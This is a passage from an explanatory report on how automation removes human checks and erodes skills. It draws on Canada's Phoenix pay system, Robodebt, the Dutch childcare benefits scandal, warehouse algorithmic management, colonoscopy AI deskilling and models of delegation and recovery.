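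The government does not expect to finish planning the Dayforce project until June 2027. It originally intended to replace Phoenix by 2034, but in January 2026 it shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two systems for a long time. This may save money, but it leaves less time to compare the systems and find mistakes. The Auditor General warned that the shorter schedule could create new risks, and that errors would carry over to Dayforce if staff did not clear the backlog first.

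The preliminary estimate for Dayforce is more than $4.2 billion, about 14 times the $310 million budget for the earlier project. Nobody can calculate the cost of reversal from these two totals. Some of the new spending is for other things, since Dayforce will handle human resources as well as pay, and the government would have had to replace its old software at some point even if Phoenix had worked. The estimate also leaves out important costs of moving every department to the new system.

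### Lost expertise or bad management?

The Auditor General called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure" of project management and oversight. Its executives cut functions to stay within budget, cancelled the pilot and launched the system despite knowing it had serious defects. Better managers could have avoided these mistakes without giving up the goal of a central pay office.

The warnings also suggest that the problem went beyond a lack of people who could notice errors. Pay advisors complained about their workload before the launch. Fourteen departments reported serious concerns, and some warned that hundreds of employees might receive the wrong pay or none at all. But the department turned the warnings into summary reports that rated everyone as ready, and it could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the ratings. The deputy minister, the department's most senior official,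 heard about the project only from the three executives, who did not pass on the serious problems. The department had also planned four internal audits of Phoenix and carried out none.

So people close to the work still knew something was wrong but had no authority to stop the project. Keeping informal checks would not have helped much unless somebody with the power to delay the launch had listened to these people. In a separate message to Parliament, the Auditor General of Canada (2018) admitted that the audit could show how the project failed but not why nobody had stopped it.

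Lost expertise still mattered. The number of files per advisor fell from 184 to 150 while staff were using the old software, so the defects in Phoenix can't explain the drop. Requests were piling up before the launch, and when the new software began to make more mistakes, the centre was short of people who could correct them by hand. The designers had also failed to draw on the departments' long experience of complicated pay cases. An advisor in the same building as a manager could probably have settled some of these cases with a short conversation.

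The audit can't establish how much of the damage came from each cause, partly because it did not examine the decision to centralise the advisors. Comparing error rates in the 46 departments that lost their advisors with those in the 55 that kept them would help, if the comparison allowed for differences in pay rules. The two causes also made each other worse. Experienced advisors could have limited the damage from bad software, and a successful pilot would have let the government wait for proof before dismissing the advisors.

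### The argument for simplifying first

The government concluded from Phoenix that it should simplify and standardise its pay rules before introducing another system, and the Auditor General treated this as a key lesson in the 2026 audit. Defenders of standardisation would welcome that conclusion. On this view, Canada had standardised too little before trying to fit its complicated rules into a commercial package, which then needed extensive customisation.

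Simpler rules make software much easier to test. If each of five allowances may or may not apply to an employee, programmers have 32 combinations to check. Abolishing two of the allowances leaves eight. Simpler rules also make it easier to return the work to people, because a new pay advisor has less to learn.

This contradicts the critics less than it may appear to. Applying complicated rules takes people with years of experience. Canada removed many of those people while keeping the rules. If it had simplified the rules first, it could have managed with less expertise and lost less when the advisors left.

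But pay rules are agreements with employees, and an allowance that is hard to program may help someone pay their rent. The government and the unions had not agreed on simpler rules by the time of the 2026 audit, so the government was paying an estimated minimum of $4 million a year for additions to Dayforce that could handle the existing ones. That is small compared with the project's total cost, but staff must also test and maintain each addition. A government could reasonably decide to keep some complicated rules and pay for both the software and the people who understand them.

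### How far the comparison with AI goes

Phoenix is most useful as a warning against dismissing staff before the new process works. The claims office could make the same mistake with AI. Once its clerks had left, they would be equally hard to replace whether the software that took over their work followed fixed rules or used a language model.

Enterprise software and AI also create a similar dependence on suppliers. Phoenix had no plan for upgrading its version of PeopleSoft, even though Oracle expected to stop supporting it in 2018, and the department had to arrange a one-year extension. An office that uses a supplier's language model must likewise plan for the supplier to withdraw it.

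The comparison between ERP and AI is weaker for standard inputs. At Alstom, some staff wrote "high-axle box" in a text field and others wrote "AHABD" for the same thing. A planner there thought nobody could program a computer to recognise that the two terms matched, but a language model can often recognise this. AI can therefore fit existing work more closely than ERP. An organisation may not need to make everyone use the same fields, and could keep more of its local practices, at least while it still has people to carry them out.

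Enterprise software also usually left people working with the data. They could enter a false price to get a part moving, or check a bill against a paper agreement. In the redesigned claims office, most claims go from the website to payment without passing anyone who could do either. That would remove some false entries, but also the chance for someone to correct a decision that makes no sense.

A programmer can usually trace a mistake in conventional pay software to a rule or a wrong entry, and running the same case again should give the same result. A language model can misread a document without breaking any written rule, and may read it differently the next time. Phoenix's mistakes were also easy to notice, because most employees know roughly what they should earn. The Canadian government therefore learned about many of the errors quickly, but in 2025 it still had cases more than six years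 old. An applicant who receives too little benefit may have no earlier payment to compare it with, so the claims office could take much longer to discover that it has a mistake to reverse.

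## Do algorithmic management and automated decisions make errors harder to see?

People have little to check the result against when software scores their work or calculates what they owe the state, whereas Canada's government employees could compare their pay with their salary. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Taxi platforms and warehouses were using it years before language models became common, so researchers have had time to study its effects. For automated public decisions, official inquiries into the worst failures provide another kind of evidence, because they could demand documents and question the people responsible.

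### What a supervisor could catch

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms and sorts the uses into six functions. Employers direct work by restricting and recommending, evaluate it by recording and rating, and discipline workers by replacing and rewarding. The table gives an example of each function from the review, next to a check that a human supervisor could have made at the same point, though not every supervisor would have.

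| Function | Example | What a supervisor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Uber hid a passenger's destination until the driver accepted the ride | Warn the driver about a bad job, or share bad jobs out |
| Recommending | Software told telecoms salespeople which customers to approach | Accept that a salesperson knew the customer better |
| Recording | A warehouse scanner logged time spent searching a bin for an item that wasn't there | Notice that somebody had stocked the bin wrongly |
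| Rating | Customers' ratings fed into a worker's score | Ignore a complaint from an unreasonable customer |
| Replacing | A platform removed drivers whose average rating fell too low | Ask what had happened before dismissing anyone |
| Rewarding | Platforms gave more work to people who accepted their assignments | Excuse someone who had refused an unsafe job |

Kellogg and colleagues argue that older factory and office controls usually left some room for discretion, because a worker could appeal to a person who might make an exception. Fully automated control removes that person, so a driver who loses access to a platform may get no explanation and have nobody to ask. Without complaints about wrong scores, managers also lose one way of finding out that scores can be wrong.

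Software also catches things that people miss. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning to decide which messages to answer first. The charity found that the word "ibuprofen", which few supervisors would have thought to prioritise, was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict that someone needed emergency help. Moving those messages up the queue cut the wait for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39.

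Some employers also add people back after automating a check. Uber asked drivers to upload a photograph of themselves each day, and software compared it with the one on file. When the result was uncertain, for example because a driver had shaved off his beard, online pieceworkers compared the two photographs. In a system like this, people review only the cases the software flags as uncertain, so they don't see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

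### What managers report

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Its summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of American managers said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firm had at least 10 of the 15 kinds of tool on the OECD's list. European firms were less likely to use software to evaluate workers (35%) than to instruct (69%) or monitor (67%) them.

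These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. It includes software that schedules shifts or records working hours, whether or not it uses AI. This helps explain why 90% of American managers reported such tools when only about 18% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

About 60% of managers said the tools improved their own decisions, which they attributed to more information, faster decisions and greater autonomy. Yet nearly two-thirds of those who used the tools had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, while 27% said they could not follow the software's logic and 27% thought it did too little to protect workers' health. American managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

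Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, most often written guidelines, but the OECD says researchers still need to find out whether such measures work. The survey also relied on managers to judge their own decisions and did not include the people those decisions affect. A manager who sees more data may feel better informed without making better decisions. JRC's *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025), a European Commission brief on a survey of workers, says there is still little evidence on how these tools change working conditions in traditional workplaces.

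### What a warehouse scanner records

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes algorithmic management from the workers' point of view. Cheon spent two years following online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of them, from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. Workers scan their badge, the shelf and each item, and the software calculates a rate from the time between scans. A gap of more than a few minutes counts as "time off task". One worker said more than two hours of it would lead to instant dismissal.

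The software measures scans, which are only part of the work. Workers said their rate fell when a conveyor belt stopped or a scanner logged them out. Someone restocking a packing station or training a new colleague may scan nothing for hours, and has to enter a code by hand to avoid looking idle. One worker's record showed an hour's break that the worker never took.

Correcting such a record depends on the managerial discretion that algorithmic management is supposed to replace. A manager asks what happened during the gap and then clears the entry, lets it stand or issues a warning. The worker wrongly recorded as taking a break was on good terms with the managers, who accepted the explanation, but the worker said that others might not be so lucky. Managers could therefore still correct errors, but their discretion also left room for the unfairness that defenders of standardisation complain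 about.

Workers have also found ways to improve their numbers. Under the software's procedure, someone shelving ten copies of a book scans a copy, shelves it, scans the shelf and repeats this for each copy. One worker instead scanned a single copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten books away together, which made the work look much faster. If the worker had miscounted, the stock record would have been wrong even though every scan was valid. Another worker printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them in one place, which avoided repeated trips around the warehouse.

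One interviewee said that some managers hid hours in the system to make their teams look more productive. Staff at head office would see fewer hours and a higher rate, with no sign that anything was wrong. As with the workarounds at Alstom's train workshop, the people closest to the work know things that the database doesn't show, and some of them have a reason to keep that information hidden.

Cheon and Erickson did not interview managers or go inside a warehouse, and workers who post about their jobs online may be unusually unhappy or inventive. The study shows how a detailed record can become false, but not how often this happens or whether a supervisor keeping records by hand would have been more accurate.

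### When managers overrule the software

Some Amazon managers, by contrast, have resisted software that advises them. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, the company has been testing systems that recommend where warehouse staff should work. Amazon planned internally to use them at dozens of North American sites and save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to switch the automation off, often to keep more people in their own area. Amazon also acknowledged in internal documents that some sites hid hours by editing time records, which supports what Cheon and Erickson's interviewee said.

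In response, the planners proposed enforcement, which one document described as the final goal for 2026. Another argued that Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. Amazon disputes the story's premise. It says that it is testing the software at a small number of American sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the story drew on an early planning document.

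The planners had a point that when a manager moves five people away from where the software recommended, nobody finds out what would have happened under the software's plan. But enforcing every recommendation would hide the problems that managers would have prevented. Amazon could learn about both by enforcing the recommendations on some randomly chosen shifts and letting managers decide on the rest. Enforcing them on every shift would remove both this comparison and managers' ability to override bad recommendations.

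*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a study using data from a large retailer, found that managers improved on the model's forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were especially uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. A warehouse manager may therefore be right to overrule the software during a snowstorm, but wrong to do so just to keep a large team.

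### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It began as a pilot in 2015, expanded rapidly in 2016 and used simple arithmetic, without machine learning. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held an annual figure from each employer. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two. A gap could mean that someone had hidden income, or only that they had worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest.

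Previously, a compliance officer normally investigated the gap and could ask the employer for payslips. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, described how the government removed most of this work and left recipients to explain the gap themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't provide the details, the software spread their annual earnings evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

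Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13. The tax record correctly shows A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that the student was overpaid by A$200 in each fortnight on the benefit, and the department demands A$2,600 that the student does not owe. Robodebt averaged income over too long a period, the opposite of the mistake in the invented school cook's award.

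The tax figure and the division were both correct. But the department also had the student's own reports of earning nothing in those 13 fortnights, which were evidence against its calculation. Comparing reports with tax records was a reasonable way to find cases worth investigating, but the department was wrong to treat the gap as proof.

Many people noticed the problem. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, but the proposal that ministers approved did not mention this. Compliance officers objected once the scheme was running. Recipients complained publicly from late 2016, and volunteers set up a website to collect their stories. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department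 did not appeal, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily find out about the rulings.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position. The government did not concede in court until November 2019 that such a debt was invalid, five years after the first legal advice and about three years after the public complaints began.

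Robodebt supports the critics' claim that removing a human step can cause great harm, but in this case officials knew about the step they were removing. Compliance officers had been checking payslips, and the savings depended on eliminating most of that work, so a better process map would not have helped. Automation mattered because it let the department go from investigating about 20,000 cases a year by hand to starting that many each week at one point. Errors increased while fewer officers were available to hear about them.

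Digital records later made it much easier to repair some of the damage. In 2020, the government said it would refund A$721 million collected on about 470,000 debts. It could identify these debts because the department had recorded how it calculated them. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Emails and drafts also allowed the Royal Commission to trace who had known about the legal problem. The government had held these records throughout, but recipients couldn't search them, and the officials who could had little reason to.

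### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents in about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, according to *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt. In more than 1,600 cases, youth-protection services took children from homes that the affair had damaged.

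The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is often cited as an example of harmful AI because the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent applications, with nationality among its risk factors. The penalty, however, came from how the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law. They held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full personal contribution to childcare costs had no right to any of the benefit. A parent who received €10,000 and could not account for the last €200 of that contribution might have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

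Officials made things worse. An anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies, and the authority stopped payments to parents who used them before it had established that those parents had done anything wrong. It also labelled many parents as deliberately or seriously at fault and then refused to let them repay in instalments.

The software influenced who came under suspicion by sending applications with high risk scores to an official for a manual check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official received no explanation of the score. An official who knows only that a family has a high risk score may easily take a missing signature as a sign of fraud. If the authority had picked applications at random and kept the same rules, it would still have ruined families, though probably fewer with a migrant background. The total of 26,000 does not show how many the model selected.

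Parents knew early on that something was wrong, but they couldn't see why. Some asked for their files and received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and parliament did not see it until 2020. In 2017, the national ombudsman also criticised the treatment of more than 200 families. In December 2020, seven years after the authority began using the model, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authority's conduct had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

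Here too, digital records helped investigators once they had access. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority established that the model used nationality and that the tax authority's systems still held the second nationality of about 1.4 million people in 2018. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that software can make discrimination easier to prove, but obtaining the proof took a regulator with legal powers.

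Frimpong contrasts the case with a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool, but nobody audited it independently and the company published no review. Outsiders therefore know why the project ended but almost nothing about whether it affected how recruiters chose people afterwards. Even if a private company's records are as complete as a government's, it may not have to show them to anyone.

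### When approval becomes a formality

The Dutch officials who checked high-risk applications were there to catch the model's mistakes, and many laws rely on a person to do the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes among people who approve each decision, people who step in only when something looks unusual, and people who review overall results. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but takes the longest, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when there are too many cases.

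Suppose a reviewer in the claims office works an eight-hour day and must finish every claim that arrives that day. Agreeing with the software takes 5 minutes, while disagreeing takes 45 because the reviewer has to phone the applicant and write down a reason.

| Claims per day | Most claims the reviewer can reject | Highest possible rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 48 | 6 | 12.5% |
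| 90 | Fewer than 1 | 0.8% |

If the software is wrong in 10% of these claims, a reviewer handling 24 or 48 claims a day has time to correct every mistake. With a daily target of 90, there are nine mistakes and not enough time to correct even one, even if the reviewer is as skilled and conscientious as before and the manual still requires a person to check each decision.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. The low rate could mean that clerks were accepting results without checking them, but they would also have made few changes if the system was nearly always right.

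A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. The Amazon managers who kept overruling their software may have had better information about their warehouses than the software had, or may have been protecting their own teams. An override rate mostly reflects how easy it is for people to disagree and what they gain by it. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, the office could put 50 claims with known mistakes in the queue without telling them. If they corrected only five, the approval step would be stopping about 10% of such errors, whatever the override rate was.

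*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. Reviewers can decide before they see the software's answer, or see a range of answers instead of one. An office can require written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which removes part of the incentive to agree. It can also limit caseloads and audit a sample of approvals. Most of these measures take staff time, so they reduce the savings that led the office to automate. An office that has promised its finance ministry it will save 37 salaries therefore has a reason to keep the approval step but omit the measures that make it effective.

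### Comparing the software with the people it replaced

Kellogg and colleagues point out that research on workplace algorithms lacks comparisons with the older processes, so it is often unclear whether the new ones are better or worse. The public cases have the same gap. A fair comparison for Robodebt would need to show what share of the debts raised by compliance officers were wrong, since the officers had also averaged income in some cases. For the Dutch scandal, it would need to set the families the model picked out against those officials chose to investigate themselves. Both cases became famous because they went so badly wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often automated decisions fail, though they are useful for learning how warnings fail.

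*Better Together?* (2025) makes the missing comparison in American child protection, where workers decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. It is one of the first randomised trials of giving people in such a job access to an algorithm's risk score. The score made workers less likely to investigate Black children, particularly those at low risk. The workers' judgement prevented some additional investigations of Hispanic children that would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. The workers and the algorithm each corrected some of the other's bias, which neither the critics nor the defenders of standardisation would have predicted from their arguments.

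The workers in the trial had two advantages over the people who checked flagged applications in the Netherlands. The law required the workers to have supporting evidence other than the score before they investigated a report of maltreatment, and they were still doing the job themselves. *Better Together?* calls for longer studies, which would need to include workers who have never made these decisions without a score.

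## Can people take the work back?

Unlike the child-protection workers, people who hand a task over to a machine may lose the ability to do it or to judge whether the machine has done it well, a loss called skill erosion. An institution that wants its work back needs to know how much skill its staff lose while the machine does the work and how long they need to regain it.

### The tasks that automation leaves to people

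Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the operator's old job because something has usually gone wrong with the process, which then requires unusual actions, and the operator is out of practice.

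An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After years of watching screens, a former expert may handle the process like a novice. The operator then has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy corrections.

The operator also lacks recent knowledge of the process. Some operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for that.

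Watching for failures is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people could not stay alert to rare events for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

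The paper bases its argument on earlier studies and doesn't measure how fast skills fade. It also deals with machinery that can go visibly wrong within minutes, while an office can take much longer to discover that its staff no longer understand their work.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

Three experienced accountants at a Finnish firm that kept other companies' accounts told researchers that they were struggling to do a task after the firm stopped using the software that used to do it. The researchers had gone there to ask how automation affected accountants in general. They eventually held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers at the firm and at the company that made the software. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first describes the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila,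 Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) analyzes it further.

The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. A company spreads the cost of an asset over several years, but it may spread it differently in its accounts than in its tax return. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 in its accounts in the first year, but €25,000 for tax. Somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. If nobody does, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

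From 2008, specialised software did this work. Accountants entered the price of each asset and the method for writing it off, and the software calculated the figures and filled in the tax forms. In 2015, managers replaced both this software and the firm's main accounting system because they wanted all departments to use one platform. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to return to spreadsheets.

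The firm's accountants no longer knew how to do some of the calculations or where figures in the tax reports came from. For a long time, nobody recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, because the accountants had not known that the old software used to record them. The firm found out when clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets did not match. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

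This ignorance had also affected the choice of the new system. The accountants had asked for some features, but they couldn't list everything the old software did. One accountant recalled that the function for recording the differences had come up as a "luxury feature" and that the firm had left it out. An organisation that has forgotten how a task works may therefore struggle to replace its software, as well as to work without it.

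### Why nobody noticed

The old software rarely made mistakes, and complaints from the tax agency almost stopped after the firm installed it. When the agency did ask about an unusual item, the software had often already generated an explanation, which one accountant copied into the reply. The software also had a help function that explained its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened it. They hardly checked the reports, although they remained legally responsible for them.

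As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and passing on changes in the law. Other accountants often ignored this internal training, since the software would apply the new rules anyway. Managers encouraged them to take outside courses but did not require it, and never tested what they knew. The accountant responsible for keeping up with the law left soon after the decision to drop the software.

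Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with four feedback loops. Doing the work attentively builds skill, which makes the work easier over time. Handing it to software makes it easier immediately, so people have less reason to practise. As they come to trust the software, they pay less attention and lose skill, which makes the task harder and increases their reliance. In the fourth loop, good results make managers complacent, so they stop enforcing training, and staff pay even less attention.

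This explanation fits what the accountants said, but the researchers could not measure how strong each loop was. Nobody had tested the accountants before or during the years of automation, so the evidence depends largely on their memories. Forgetting was also only part of the problem, since one accountant had never done fixed-asset work by hand before the software arrived.

### How the accountants relearned the task

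The accountants studied tax rules and the old software's manual. They could still open old client records in the software, so they compared its results with their own calculations and worked out some of its methods. Consultants from the software company helped trace the missing differences and correct the reports. The firm also ran workshops on example cases, sent the accountants on outside courses, made attendance compulsory this time, and had them write manuals.

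By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though the researchers did not test whether those skills had fully recovered. The firm then added some automation to the new system but expected the accountants to understand what it did.

The case shows that people can take back specialised office work, but this firm had unusually good help. The tax rules were public, the head of the unit knew the task well, and the software company still employed experts. The claims office could learn the benefit rules in the same way, but it couldn't buy advice about the warehouse's payslips because its software supplier never knew anything was wrong with them.

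### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The accountants had used their software for years. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a much faster effect. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Towards the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. After that, the system was switched on for some days and off for others, on a random schedule.

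The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the centres introduced it. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

| Period | Examinations | Examinations that found an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
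|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, system off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, system on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. However, advanced adenomas were too rare to rule out a modest decline.

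Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They told The Hospitalist that a fall in several centres and among most of the doctors suggested a real change in behaviour. Healthcare in Europe quoted Omer Ahmad of University College London calling the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

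### What else could explain the fall

Poland suspended its national bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose by 74%, from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Because the suspension was national, it could explain why detection fell in all four centres.

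The detection rate with AI switched on adds to the doubt. It was 25.3%, below the rate before the centres had AI, although 20 earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Doctors may have become careless even with the system on, but a change in the patients would also lower detection with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because their doctors had already become worse at working without it.

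The fall was also largest in the centres that started with the highest rates. Some of those centres may have had high rates in the first period by chance, then returned to their usual rates.

A stronger study would include similar doctors who never used AI. As Heydari (2026) explains in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, testing people without AI shows what they can do now, not what they could have done if they had never used it. If doctors at centres without AI also found fewer adenomas in early 2022, something other than AI probably caused the drop.

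Later work has not settled the question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which examines doctors in Norway, also calls the evidence scarce and notes that studies of everyday practice have raised doubts about how much AI improves detection. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American in 2026 that more studies were needed and that deskilling had no established solution.

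Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for 28 years, especially as they still did almost half their examinations without AI. They may have been paying less attention because they expected help. That would harm patients just as much, but it should be easier to reverse, perhaps with a warning and a few weeks of feedback. To distinguish lost skill from reduced attention, researchers would need to follow the doctors after the centres removed AI altogether.

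Some abilities may also last longer than others. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that airline pilots kept their manual flying skills well but got worse at the thinking that automation had taken over. But the evidence is mixed, because one of the papers it cites for this has a title stating that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills.

### A model of forgetting and relearning

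Park and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of what happens over longer periods. Its main equation is:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human ability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. The left-hand side is the speed at which ability changes. The first term on the right describes learning, and the second describes forgetting:

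- α sets the overall speed of learning.
- (H + ε) means that people learn faster when they already know something. The small number ε, usually 0.01 in the paper, allows for learning from scratch through education or training.
- (1 − H) slows learning as people approach full competence.
- (1 − D) means that people learn only from the work they still do themselves.
- βHD is the loss from disuse. It grows with the forgetting speed β, the ability people have to lose, and the share of work they delegate.

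Suppose a clerk has an ability of 0.8, with a learning rate α of 0.5 a year, a forgetting rate β of 0.2 a year and ε at zero. If the clerk delegates half the claims, learning adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.04 a year, while forgetting removes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08, so the clerk gets worse. If the clerk delegates a fifth of the claims, learning adds 0.064 and forgetting removes 0.032, so the clerk improves.

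A second equation describes how D changes. People delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are, and when others around them delegate. Falling ability therefore leads to more delegation, which lowers ability further. In simulations, average ability collapses once the AI reaches about 85% of full human competence. Park and colleagues say this threshold is a hypothesis from the model, not an observation.

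### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues argue that a group whose ability has fallen close to zero cannot recover it on any practical timescale. The equation gives a less drastic result for an office that stops using AI (D = 0). The table shows how many years the office would take to reach an ability of 0.8 if α were 0.5 a year, an invented value.

| Ability when the office stops using AI | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
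|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.1 | 7.2 years | 6.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 0 | Never | 11.9 years | 6.9 years |

Once people start doing the work again, the only office that never recovers is one with no ability and no way to learn from scratch (ε = 0). With ε at 0.01, an office that starts with no ability recovers in about 12 years, which is still far too long for someone waiting for a benefit. If the office kept delegating everything, (1 − D) would be zero, so nobody would learn and its ability would stay at zero.

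The paper's supplement gives a much longer recovery time, about 2,000 time units for ability to rise from 0 to 0.5 when α is 0.05 and ε is 0.01. Solving the equation gives about 92. The larger figure matches 1/(αε), which doesn't account for learning speeding up as ability returns.

Park and colleagues' estimates from school mathematics scores in 15 countries do not support their further claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. They put the learning rate (α) at 0.013 and the forgetting rate (β) at 0.004, which appear to be yearly rates, and the average ability in rich countries in 2003 at about 0.64. Ten years of complete delegation would lower that ability to about 0.61, and about eight years without AI would restore it. Recovery would take centuries if ability started from zero, but at the estimated forgetting rate it would not fall close to zero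 in a decade.

All these times depend on α and β, which nobody has measured for benefits clerks. For doctors, Park and colleagues take β from the Polish study. If the decline they fit to its data continued at the same rate, detection would fall by about 65% in a year, but a three-month comparison cannot confirm that. The school estimate uses internet access as a stand-in for delegation, and many other things affected mathematics scores over the same two decades. The model is more useful for showing what an office would have to measure than for predicting how long recovery would take.

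### Why similar people may end up with different skills

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar model to study who becomes dependent in the first place. In the model, if people always delegate the same share of their work, their starting skill makes no difference in the long run. With the paper's default rate of forgetting, someone who always delegates 20% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67 out of 1, and someone who delegates half ends up with 0.33.

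If people adjust how much they delegate by comparing their own results with the AI's, they drift towards either full skill with no delegation or no skill with complete delegation. Their starting skill and their starting reliance on AI together determine which one they reach.

Suppose the AI has a skill of 0.5 and two clerks start at the same level. In the default model, their outcomes depend on whether they start by delegating more or less than a third of claims. A clerk who starts at 30% eventually masters the work and stops using the AI, while one who starts at 40% ends up delegating everything. If the AI's skill is 0.7, the first clerk becomes dependent too. Better AI does better work but puts more people at risk of becoming dependent on it.

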